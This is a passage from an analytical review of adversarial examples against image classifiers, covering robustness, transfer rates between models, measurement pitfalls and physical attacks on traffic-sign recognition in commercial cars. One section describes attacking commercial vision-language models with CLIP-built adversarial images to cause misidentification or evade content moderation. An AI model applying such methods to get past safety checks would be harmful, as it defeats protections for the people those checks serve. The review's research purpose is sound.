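The complaint also covered detectors, which *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested on adversarial patches. Detectors built on VGG16, an older convolutional network, did best on patches that had appeared in training and were often about 99% accurate. Detectors built on a vision transformer did better on new patches, so a test that used only familiar patches would have favoured VGG16 despite its weaker results on new ones.

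### Robust networks and human categories

An attacker can also drop the original photograph and the budget altogether. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagree. For example, one network should see a lion and the other a race car. An evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimise

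$$-\log p_1(A\mid x)-\log p_2(B\mid x),$$

where $p_1(A\mid x)$ is the probability that the first network gives to class $A$, and $p_2(B\mid x)$ the probability that the second gives to class $B$. The search used no gradients, so masked gradients could not have misled it. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 such images from four networks and eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements for each image.

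Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. Whichever class a person chooses, exactly one of the two networks agrees, so the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. The networks' scores therefore show only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

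Seventeen other robust models that had no part in making the images provide a better test. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were selected because robust networks disagree about them, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary photographs. But people found most of the images reasonably clear, and the models' mistakes did not depend on a tiny perturbation. Salvatore and colleagues similarly found that even the most robust networks confidently assign classes to images that look like noise.

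### Enough data, or an unavoidable limit

Between 2017 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 45.8% to 75.28% under attack and from 87.3% to 93.6% on clean images, even though the later network faced a stronger test. Both accuracies could not have risen if the trade-off between them were fixed, so this is good evidence that early networks lacked data, size and computation, as the fifth view holds. It is much weaker evidence that more of these would be enough to remove the weakness. According to the fitted curves, achieving the remaining improvement through scale alone would require an impractical increase in scale, and the networks would still have trained against only one kind of perturbation.

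The ceiling near 90% gives little support to the claim that the weakness is unavoidable. Much of the shortfall from 100% may come from images whose labels are no longer right, and a classifier that saw exactly what people see would lose points on them too. Prescott and colleagues estimated that the concentration of the data permits a robust accuracy above 93%. Neither limit explains the roughly 15 points between today's best network and the ceiling. That gap could come from inefficient training methods or a real computational barrier, and the scaling experiments cannot distinguish these because they tested only one method.

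## Why one adversarial example can fool different models

How often adversarial examples transfer from a source model to a victim model matters for security. It also helps test explanations of why adversarial examples exist, because a good explanation should predict which models share a weakness.

### Which images to count

Suppose a source model classifies 100 images correctly and the victim model classifies 90 of them correctly. An untargeted attack on those 90 images fools the source on 60, and 30 of those 60 adversarial examples also fool the victim. Of the 30 examples that don't fool the source, 3 fool the victim. The victim still gets the other 10 images wrong, as before the attack.

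| Images in the denominator | Calculation | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 43/100 | 43% |
| Images that both models classify correctly without an attack | 33/90 | 37% |
| The same, but only where the attack fooled the source | 30/60 | 50% |

The 43% is misleading because it includes ten errors that the victim model makes even without an attack. The 37% is the attacker's chance of turning a correct answer into a wrong one, and the 50% measures how much the two models' weaknesses overlap. Both are useful, and they are nearly equal when an attack almost always fools the source model. The denominator for either should include only images that both models classify correctly.

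For targeted attacks, an example counts as transferred only if the victim predicts the class that the attacker chose.

### Early tests on ImageNet

The first studies of transfer used small images such as MNIST digits. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues instead tested 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. They built untargeted examples on each network by maximising its loss over 100 steps. These are the transfer rates.

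| Source model | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87% | 82% | 81% | 89% |
| ResNet-101 | 81% | – | 79% | 79% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | – | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 83% | 83% | – | 95% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% | 62% | 66% | 81% | – |

The perturbations were large, with a root mean square of about 23 levels out of 255, nearly three times the maximum under a budget of 8/255. Perturbations with a root mean square below 2 still fooled the source model but transferred poorly. Even at the larger size, targeted examples transferred at rates of 4% or less.

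Liu and colleagues then attacked several networks at once by maximising the average probability the networks gave the target class. Examples built on four of the networks made the fifth predict the target class between 11% and 46% of the time. Untargeted examples built this way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with smaller perturbations than before. They also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image classification service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged that the service returned labels close to the target for 2% of the examples built on VGG-16 alone and 18% of those built on four networks.

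Zhang and Li's later Inception V3 test used AlexNet, ResNet-34, a DenseNet and VGG-19 as victim models. Untargeted FGSM examples transferred 52% to 67% of the time, while targeted ones almost never transferred. Zhang and Li concluded that the transfer rate grows with the size of the perturbation, but two of their results do not fit this rule.

| Attack | Average change per pixel value, out of 255 | Transfer rate |
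|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.49 | 10.5–30.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.76 | 2.9–5.3% |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both look for the smallest perturbation that fools the source, but DeepFool transferred several times as often with smaller changes. (The survey also lists a high transfer rate among the Carlini-Wagner attack's advantages.) The victims' ordinary errors probably don't explain the difference. AlexNet misclassifies about four in ten ImageNet photographs without any attack, so the Carlini-Wagner rate of 4.3% on AlexNet is possible only if the survey excluded such errors. The rule makes more sense within a single attack, because pushing an example further past the source's decision boundary usually helps it cross the victim's. When different attacks are compared, the direction of the perturbation also matters.

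### How newer attacks transfer better

Wang, Ge and colleagues (February 2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and made the adversarial examples on ResNet-50. The models and defences attacked included convolutional networks, vision transformers (such as ViT and Swin) and five defences. The table gives the share of images that each model misclassified after some of the untargeted attacks.

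| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception V3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the source model but reduces transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that the attack adapts to details of ResNet-50 that other networks lack. Part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbation, because one-step FGSM always uses the full budget, whereas small steps can partly cancel.

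Momentum reduces the overfitting by carrying over earlier gradients. With $L$ for the source's loss and $\mu$ for the share that is carried over, the direction of each step is the sign of

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}.$$

MEF, the best of the gradient methods, looks for a perturbation that still works after further small changes. In general form, such attacks solve

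$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \min_{\|\xi\|\le r}\ L(x+\delta+\xi,\,y),$$

where $\xi$ is a second perturbation that tries to undo the damage. This favours broad regions of high loss over narrow peaks. If the victim's loss has roughly the same shape as the source's but is slightly shifted, a broad region is more likely to overlap with its counterpart in the victim. OPS uses gradients from many randomly transformed versions of the image.

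A simple model shows why combining gradients can help so much. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all networks share and a part of length 5 that is unique to that network. The unique parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other. The gradients of two networks then have a cosine similarity of 1/26, or about 0.04, so they look almost unrelated. If the attacker averages the gradients of 25 networks, the unique parts shrink to a length of 1 while the shared part stays the same. The cosine similarity between this average and the victim's gradient is 0.14, more than three times as high. Transformed copies of an image give less independent gradients than different networks do, so the real gain per gradient should be smaller. These methods also take more computation because they need many gradients per step.

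Targeted transfer has improved as well. CFM, the best of the targeted methods that work on a network's features, mixes features of clean images into those of the attacked image. It made VGG-16 predict the chosen class 54.2% of the time and ViT 21.6% of the time. L2T, a general-purpose attack, did better, reaching 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. It also beat Everywhere on every undefended victim in the table by Wang, Ge and colleagues, although they rank Everywhere first among image-transforming methods. These attacks took 300 steps at twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Against an adversarially trained victim, all three attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time.

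### What the explanations predict

Under the linear view, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so their gradients should point in similar directions. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were close to 90 degrees apart. They concluded that this explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues had tested on small images, does not hold for large models.

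The finding weakens the linear explanation without refuting it. If the victim's decision boundary is roughly flat and lies at a distance $d_V$ from the image, a perturbation of length $r$ crosses it when

$$r\cos\theta>d_V ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and the shortest route to the boundary. With a cosine of 0.05, the attacker has to go 20 times as far as the victim's smallest adversarial perturbation. That is feasible, since FGSM's perturbations in the survey were about 30 times as large as DeepFool's. A weak alignment of gradients could therefore produce a lot of transfer at large budgets and very little at small ones.

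Concentration of measure explains why errors are close to most images, but not why two models should make the same errors. To explain that, the geometric view needs an extra assumption, and Zhang and Li adopt the idea that the adversarial regions of different models share a large subspace. Liu and colleagues provide some support. They plotted the predictions of five networks in a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The region in which a network gave the right answer had nearly the same outline for all five.

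The same plots suggest why small perturbations and targeted ones transfer badly. VGG-16 had a small area of wrong predictions inside its region of correct ones. The other networks did not, so an example from that area would fool only VGG-16. Each network predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 classes across the whole plane, and far from the photograph their wrong predictions differed. However, the plots cover only one image, and the alignment of the boundaries still needs explaining.

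In the non-robust features account, the alignment arises because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. Nakkiran's perturbations support this account because they carried no useful features and hardly transferred. In the superposition view, the networks must also store their features in similar arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues raised the transfer rate between small artificial networks from 5% to 98% by making those arrangements more alike. If robust learning needs more data, larger models or more computation, that would explain why many models are fragile, but not by itself why the same perturbation fools them.

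Transfer between two models is often asymmetric. ResNet-152 examples fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, but GoogLeNet examples fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. Similarity alone cannot explain this, because the angle between two gradients, or the overlap between two sets of features, is the same in both directions. The victim's distance to its own boundary, $d_V$ in the formula, can differ between the two models, and GoogLeNet was the easiest victim for every other network. The source also matters. GoogLeNet examples fooled VGG-16 as often as ResNet examples did, but they fooled the three ResNets much less often than VGG-16 examples did.

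Similarity in architecture only partly predicts how well attacks transfer between models. In the February benchmark, attacks built on ResNet-50 worked much better on convolutional networks than on ViT, as expected if similar designs learn similar features. But eight of the ten attacks built on ViT worked better on VGG-16, a convolutional network, than on Swin, which is a transformer like ViT. VGG-16 is probably just easier to fool, and the benchmark also counts its ordinary errors as successful attacks. Among the networks that Liu and colleagues tested, examples built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than examples built on the two larger ResNets did.

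### Robust source models

If feature-based accounts are right, perturbations built on an ordinary network should mostly change fragile patterns, so they should have little effect on an adversarially trained (robust) network. Perturbations built on a robust network have to change robust patterns, which both kinds of network use. They should transfer to both if the perturbation budget is large enough to change those patterns much.

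Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested how well adversarial examples transfer between two copies of ResNet-50, one trained in the ordinary way and one adversarially. At a budget of 4/255, PGD examples built on the ordinary copy fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, while those built on the robust copy fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. The robust copy is harder to fool in general, since white-box PGD succeeded against it only 32.2% of the time, compared with 100% for the ordinary copy. Dividing each transfer rate by the victim's white-box rate gives 1.2% and 5.6%, so the asymmetry remains. Both rates are low, so two networks with the same architecture can evidently share very few weaknesses.

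The result was very different at the larger budget of 16/255. PGD examples built on a robust Swin network fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, while examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary networks only 6.2% of the time.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026; first posted in November 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. The researchers ran nine attacks in a study of 181 models and measured how far each attack raised the victims' error rate above its normal level. These are the average increases over the nine attacks, in percentage points.

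| Dataset and budget | Source | Undefended victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Defended | 14.7–22.2 | 7.2–9.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Defended | 5.4–8.2 | 3.4–4.4 |

Here, undefended sources worked far better than robust ones against undefended victims. The budget is a likely reason for the difference between the two papers. A perturbation of 4/255 can reverse fragile patterns but can barely change the patterns a robust source uses, whereas 16/255 can change both. The papers also used different victims and attacks, so an experiment that varied only the budget would be a better test.

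Results from the LGV attack support the idea that a source model's training matters more than its design. LGV retrains the source with large steps before attacking it. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 source, it raised the error rate of undefended victims by 89.5 points, while no other attack raised it by more than 27. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the retraining undoes the source's robustness.

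Robust networks also share weaknesses with one another. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped whether each pixel value raises the loss, lowers it or hardly affects it. Maps from different ordinary networks were almost unrelated, which agrees with the nearly perpendicular gradients reported in 2016. Maps from robust networks with different architectures were positively related and concentrated on the objects in the picture. Plain PGD transferred between robust networks as well as OPS did, at about 6% on average for a budget of 4/255. The gradients of robust networks already point in partly shared directions, so elaborate ways of finding those directions add little.

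### Why reported rates can be too high or too low

Counting images the victim would misclassify without an attack inflates transfer rates. In the February benchmark, the weak ten-step FGSM attack appears to fool an adversarially trained victim 39.7% of the time, and the much stronger MEF attack only 47.6%. The attacks probably didn't cause most of these errors. The benchmark's averages also include the source model, ResNet-50, and removing it lowers the average for ten-step FGSM from 27.7% to 21.7%.

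Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the common budget of 16/255 is a bigger problem, because it allows visible distortion, which can cause errors even when models share no weakness. In July 2026 they proposed stricter tests that use a smaller budget or require models to predict a particular wrong class. They counted only images that every compared model had classified correctly. The average transfer rates from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary networks were as follows.

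| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

These figures show how much transfer depends on a large budget, but they do not show that distortion caused the difference, because any attack gets weaker when its budget shrinks. PGD had the same 16/255 budget as OPS and fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time, so distortion of that size is not enough by itself. OPS might still produce a more damaging kind of distortion. Applying its perturbations to images they were not made for, or flipping them as in the experiments on people, would be a more direct test.

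The two 2026 benchmarks also report different transfer rates at the same budget. MEF examples built on ResNet-50 fooled a ViT 68.4% of the time in the February benchmark and 33.8% in the July one. Ordinary errors cannot explain most of this gap, because the February ViT misclassified only 7.5% of images even under ten-step FGSM. The two teams probably used different versions of the networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that newer versions of the standard ResNets are more robust than older ones, so a transfer rate means little unless the researchers name the exact version.

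Evaluations can also make transfer look rarer than it is. Most benchmarks build their examples only on undefended sources, which work poorly against defended victims. With undefended sources, the best of the nine attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 victims by 4.6 percentage points. With a defended source, the best attack raised it by 17.2 points. The robustness of the defended source made little difference.

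An attacker therefore gains from knowing whether the victim is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice of models as a game. The victims' error rates for one attack on ImageNet were as follows.

| | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended source | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended source | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender always uses a defended model and says so, the attacker chooses a defended source and causes an error rate of 36.4%. If the defender secretly uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, defended and undefended sources both cause an error rate of 36.1%, and the attacker cannot do better. Secrecy gains the defender about 0.3 points in this case, and at most about one point for any attack in the study. This small benefit depends on the attacker knowing nothing else about the victim.

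Purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, can share weaknesses too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built adversarial examples using one purifier, then tested them on eight others and on the classifier alone. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the average success rate was 80.4%. But every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50, and the attacker had full access to it. The result shows that an attack built using one purifier can work against others, but an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse.

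### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually contain an image encoder that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Many encoders are similar to the public CLIP models, so an attacker can use CLIP to craft adversarial images without knowing anything about the language model.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) used ordinary PGD to attack several CLIP models at once, much as Liu and colleagues had attacked several classifiers in 2016. The altered images misled commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify a person or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and task.

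How well an adversarial image transfers depends heavily on the attacker's goal. The paper reports that images designed to make a model misidentify their content transfer consistently, while images designed to make it break its rules or follow hidden instructions transfer unreliably. It attributes this to low-level visual representations that different systems share. A perturbation that changes how the encoder represents an image can cause a misidentification while the rest of the system works normally. To make a model break its rules, an attacker also has to overcome its safety training, which differs between companies.

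Transfer again depends on how the encoders were trained. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept one language model fixed and swapped its image encoder. At a budget of 4/255, examples built on ordinary CLIP changed a correct answer to a wrong one at most 0.6% of the time when the model used an adversarially trained encoder. Between different adversarially trained encoders, the rate was 6% to 12%, compared with 13% to 14% when examples were used on the encoder they were built for. A company that replaced ordinary CLIP with a public adversarially trained encoder would block most examples built on ordinary CLIP, but an attacker could build new ones on an adversarially trained encoder too.

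## How reliably a planned attack works outside the laboratory

Transfer rates are averages over many images and models, but an attacker with only one attempt needs a specific adversarial example to fool a specific system, often through a camera. Researchers disagree about whether careful preparation can make such an attack reliable.

### Adversarial examples on paper

In most experiments the attacker edits the exact pixel values that the model receives. Sun, Tan and Zhou (2018), in *A survey of practical adversarial example attacks*, point out that real attackers usually cannot do this. They control only the object in front of the camera. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera does not record a printed pattern pixel by pixel. Zhang and Li describe the resulting loss of effect as adversarial instability. Blurring and resizing can also cause it.

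Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) were the first to measure this loss of effectiveness, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed adversarial examples on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light from roughly straight in front, and gave the cropped pictures to the Inception V3 network. They took the examples that had fooled the network on the computer and calculated the share it classified correctly from the photographs, which they called the destruction rate.

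For each setting, the researchers used 102 random images, then 102 images that a careful attacker might select. For each selected image, the network classified the original correctly and misclassified the adversarial version with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rates follow.

| Attack | Budget | Random images | Selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 16/255 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
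| FGSM, one step | 4/255 | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Many steps, untargeted | 16/255 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Many steps, untargeted | 4/255 | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 16/255 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 4/255 | 90.3% | 91.9% |

FGSM was the weakest attack on a computer, but its examples survived printing and photography best. Many-step attacks produce finer perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Choosing examples that the model misclassified with high confidence helped with FGSM but made the many-step attacks less successful, probably because the model's confidence in the many-step examples depended on exact pixel values. An attacker who tested those examples only on a computer would therefore have kept the ones less likely to work when photographed.

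In a separate test on 1,000 images, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and untargeted many-step examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the many-step examples. Lighting may therefore matter less than Zhang and Li suggest, at least when it changes evenly across the picture.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, says that the printed examples seem to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and found that plain FGSM and PGD examples stopped working once printed, a worse result for the attacker than in 2016. When the attack accounted for printing, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Those examples worked poorly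 before printing, so preparing an example for one set of conditions can make it less effective in another.

### Stop signs at two distances

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that a moving car defeats such attacks because it sees a sign from many distances and angles. They photographed real stop signs from a car, perturbed the pictures, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. They then tested whether YOLO, a detector that locates and names objects in a scene, still found a stop sign.

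| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Many steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an optimisation method that makes smaller changes | 34% | 33% |

The many-step attack more than halved detection at 0.5 metres and had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. But the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the test is weak evidence about how the attack would affect a system that works well at that distance. Distance also doesn't always weaken an attack. FGSM examples built on a separate traffic-sign classifier had coarser patterns, and YOLO found 47% of them at the shorter distance and 7% at the longer one, compared with 67% and 30% of the matching unaltered signs. That comparison used only 30 signs.

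Lu and colleagues did not design their perturbations to withstand changes in viewpoint. They asked whether anyone could construct examples that work in most viewing conditions, and suggested that adversarial examples might have little practical importance if nobody could.

### Preparing for many views at once

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, first posted the same month, showed that such examples exist. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which looks for a perturbation that works on average over a chosen range of views. In general form, it solves

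$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L\big(t(x+\delta),\,y\big)\big],$$

where $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and the perturbation has to stay small. A pattern that works from only one angle contributes little to this average, so the search favours patterns that survive. The same principle works for solid objects if $t$ includes the rendering of a three-dimensional shape. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles.

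*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) applied a similar idea to a real stop sign, using black and white stickers. The classifier gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen on every image taken in the laboratory and on 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving vehicle. The stickers were easy to see, so the altered sign is an adversarial example only in the wider sense that people still recognise it as a stop sign.

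Lu's team replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the classifier had received pictures already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign first and never places its box exactly, so the attacker has another source of variation to overcome. Two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised the stickered signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) tried to avoid the problem of viewpoint by putting the perturbation on the camera, where it does not change size as an object approaches, but the attacker then needs access to the camera.

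Physical attacks don't have to fail when the camera moves, because an attacker can optimise the pattern over different views. But the attacker can't learn from this whether the pattern will work on a model whose parameters are secret.

### Katzir and Elovici's experiments

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, consider attackers who cannot risk failure. One example is a state spying operation that takes months or years to plan and would expose valuable methods if discovered. Another is a traveller who wants to pass an airport's face recognition system undetected. Katzir and Elovici argue that even an 80% chance of success is unacceptable for the traveller, because it leaves a 20% chance of detection.

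They first tested an attacker who knows the victim's architecture, training method and training data, and lacks only its parameters.

1. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits as the source model.
2. They chose 1,000 test digits and built 100 adversarial examples of each, or 100,000 in total.
3. They trained 100 victim models in the same way as the source, changing only the random starting weights.
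4. For each example, they recorded the share of victims it fooled.

On average, an example fooled 8% of the victims and made 2% of them give the same wrong answer as the source. Very few digits had an average fooling rate of 80% or more, and none had a rate above 60% for producing the source's wrong answer.

A second experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 images, again with 100 examples of each, and 101 copies of the VGG-19 network. Another reused the MNIST examples against 100 random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. In that experiment, the attacker knew the training data but not the type of model. The table gives the average transfer rate and how much the rate varied between examples.

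| Victims | Average transfer rate | Standard deviation among examples of one image | Standard deviation among all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same architecture as the source | 8% | 2 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, same architecture as the source | 36% | 19 points | 45 points |
| MNIST, random forests | 74% | 13 points | 37 points |

The source model's starting weights also mattered. Katzir and Elovici built matching sets of CIFAR-10 examples on two source models that differed only in those weights. The two sets gave the same result against a victim about 80% of the time. When they left out examples that had fooled no victim from either source, agreement fell to 27%, or 14% for the attacker's chosen class. This filter is severe because it removes only cases of agreement.

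In Katzir and Elovici's explanation, an example transfers if the victim's decision boundary also passes between it and the original image. Where training data are sparse, the position of that boundary depends partly on the random starting weights, which an attacker cannot know. They conclude that nobody can predict without the victim's parameters whether an individual example will transfer, and that attackers who are sensitive to failure will probably not rely on transfer.

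### How far the results support the conclusion

The 8% is a poor estimate of what a careful attacker could achieve, because the examples in these experiments were unusually weak. Katzir and Elovici used HopSkipJump, which finds examples just past the source model's decision boundary, so a slight difference in the victim's boundary was enough to defeat them. An attacker who wanted an example to transfer would push it much further past the boundary, and newer attacks with larger budgets fool most undefended networks.

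The attacker in the first two experiments could also have tested examples in advance. Anyone who knows the architecture, method and data can train 100 networks like the victim and measure which examples fool most of them. The attacker can then choose the examples most likely to work, although Katzir and Elovici treat the wide variation among examples as a sign of unpredictability.

The CIFAR-10 figures even suggest that this would work well. With an average of 36%, the standard deviation could reach at most 48 points, and only if every example fooled either all the victims or none. The reported 45 points is close to that maximum. If that figure is correct, most examples fooled nearly all the victims or nearly none, and rehearsal would usually predict the result on a new victim. But this is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that perfect transfer was extremely rare.

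Testing an example in advance still cannot guarantee that it will work. Suppose an attacker picks an example and then tests it on 100 newly trained networks, and it fools all of them. The attacker can be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than 3% of further networks of the same kind. The estimate does not apply to a different kind of victim, since examples' transfer rates to the convolutional networks and to the random forests had a correlation of only 0.24. Katzir and Elovici's conclusion is therefore much stronger for a victim of unknown design than for one the attacker can imitate.

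### When a chance of failure is acceptable

How much certainty an attacker needs depends on the stakes. Let $G$ be the gain from success, $L$ the loss from failure and $p$ the chance of success. Attacking pays on average only if

$$pG-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If the loss from a failed attack is nine times the gain $G$ from a successful one, the probability of success $p$ has to exceed 90%. At 80%, the attacker expects to lose $0.2\times 9G-0.8G$, or $G$, per attempt. An 80% chance is enough only if the loss is less than four times the gain. Katzir and Elovici's traveller wants absolute certainty, but under this rule, an attacker needs it only when the loss is unlimited. The traveller would also have to compare the attack with other disguises, which can fail too.

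For a spammer, a failed message costs almost nothing. If $L$ is a thousandth of $G$, a success rate of 0.1% is enough. Retrying helps as well. With an 8% chance per attempt and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-0.92^n,$$

which passes 90% at 28 attempts. Real attempts on one victim are not independent. In the MNIST experiment, examples of the same digit had very similar transfer rates, so an attacker would gain more from changing the digit than from trying another perturbation of it.

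An attacker who can query the victim model doesn't need to predict whether examples will transfer, because the attacker can see from its outputs which ones work. HopSkipJump was originally designed for that situation, and Katzir and Elovici adapted it for a source model whose parameters they knew. If the target is a product on general sale, the attacker can also buy or rent one and test the attack on it first.

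### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on four recent car models from popular brands. The attacks use stickers to hide a sign from the car's recognition system. The researchers reproduced three of them, building each on two public detectors, and fooled those detectors between 60.5% and 98.7% of the time. Having to locate the sign therefore does not by itself make a detector safe.

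Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. Wang and colleagues tested each pair with three attacks and two source detectors, trying each of the 30 combinations three times. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

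The published success rates did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while the two that worked had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. Both succeeded against the stop-sign function of the same car, and each worked with only one of its two source detectors. This supports Katzir and Elovici's claim that an attacker cannot tell in advance which attack will work. Rehearsal would still help, because someone who rented that model of car would have found an attack that worked repeatedly. But three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

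Three of the four cars remember signs, which makes hiding them harder. Wang and colleagues showed a car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. The car still responded as if the sign were there. Such a car has to miss the sign at every moment when it could detect it, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. If there are $n$ independent moments and an attack works at each with probability $q$, the chances are

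$$q^n\ \text{for hiding a sign,}\qquad 1-(1-q)^n\ \text{for faking one.}$$

The 2017 sticker attack worked in 84.8% of video frames. If $q=84.8\%$ and hiding must work at all ten moments, it would succeed 19% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real frames are not independent. Wang and colleagues used their own model of memory to test some hiding attacks that had succeeded about 50% to 90% of the time by earlier measures. These attacks succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the detector.

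However, memory cannot explain which cars resisted. The only car without it withstood all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues suggest only that memory may be one major factor.

The tests took place in good light at 5 mph, so a car needed about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 25 mph it would take less than five seconds and have fewer chances to detect the sign, so hiding a sign from the car might be easier on a real road. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. That result is compatible with the later tests, which also found a system with a repeatable weakness, although other systems resisted.

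### Patterns that confuse depth perception

Attacks on depth perception may depend less on the details of a particular model. A stereo camera takes pictures through two lenses side by side and finds the same point in both. The point's shift between the pictures is larger for near objects, and its distance is proportional to one divided by the shift. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, a repeating pattern makes several shifts look equally good. If the pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, the cost $C$ of matching point $x$ at shift $d$ satisfies

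$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$. Suppose an object 15 metres away has a shift of 20 pixels and carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. A shift of 30 pixels fits just as well and would place the object at 10 metres.

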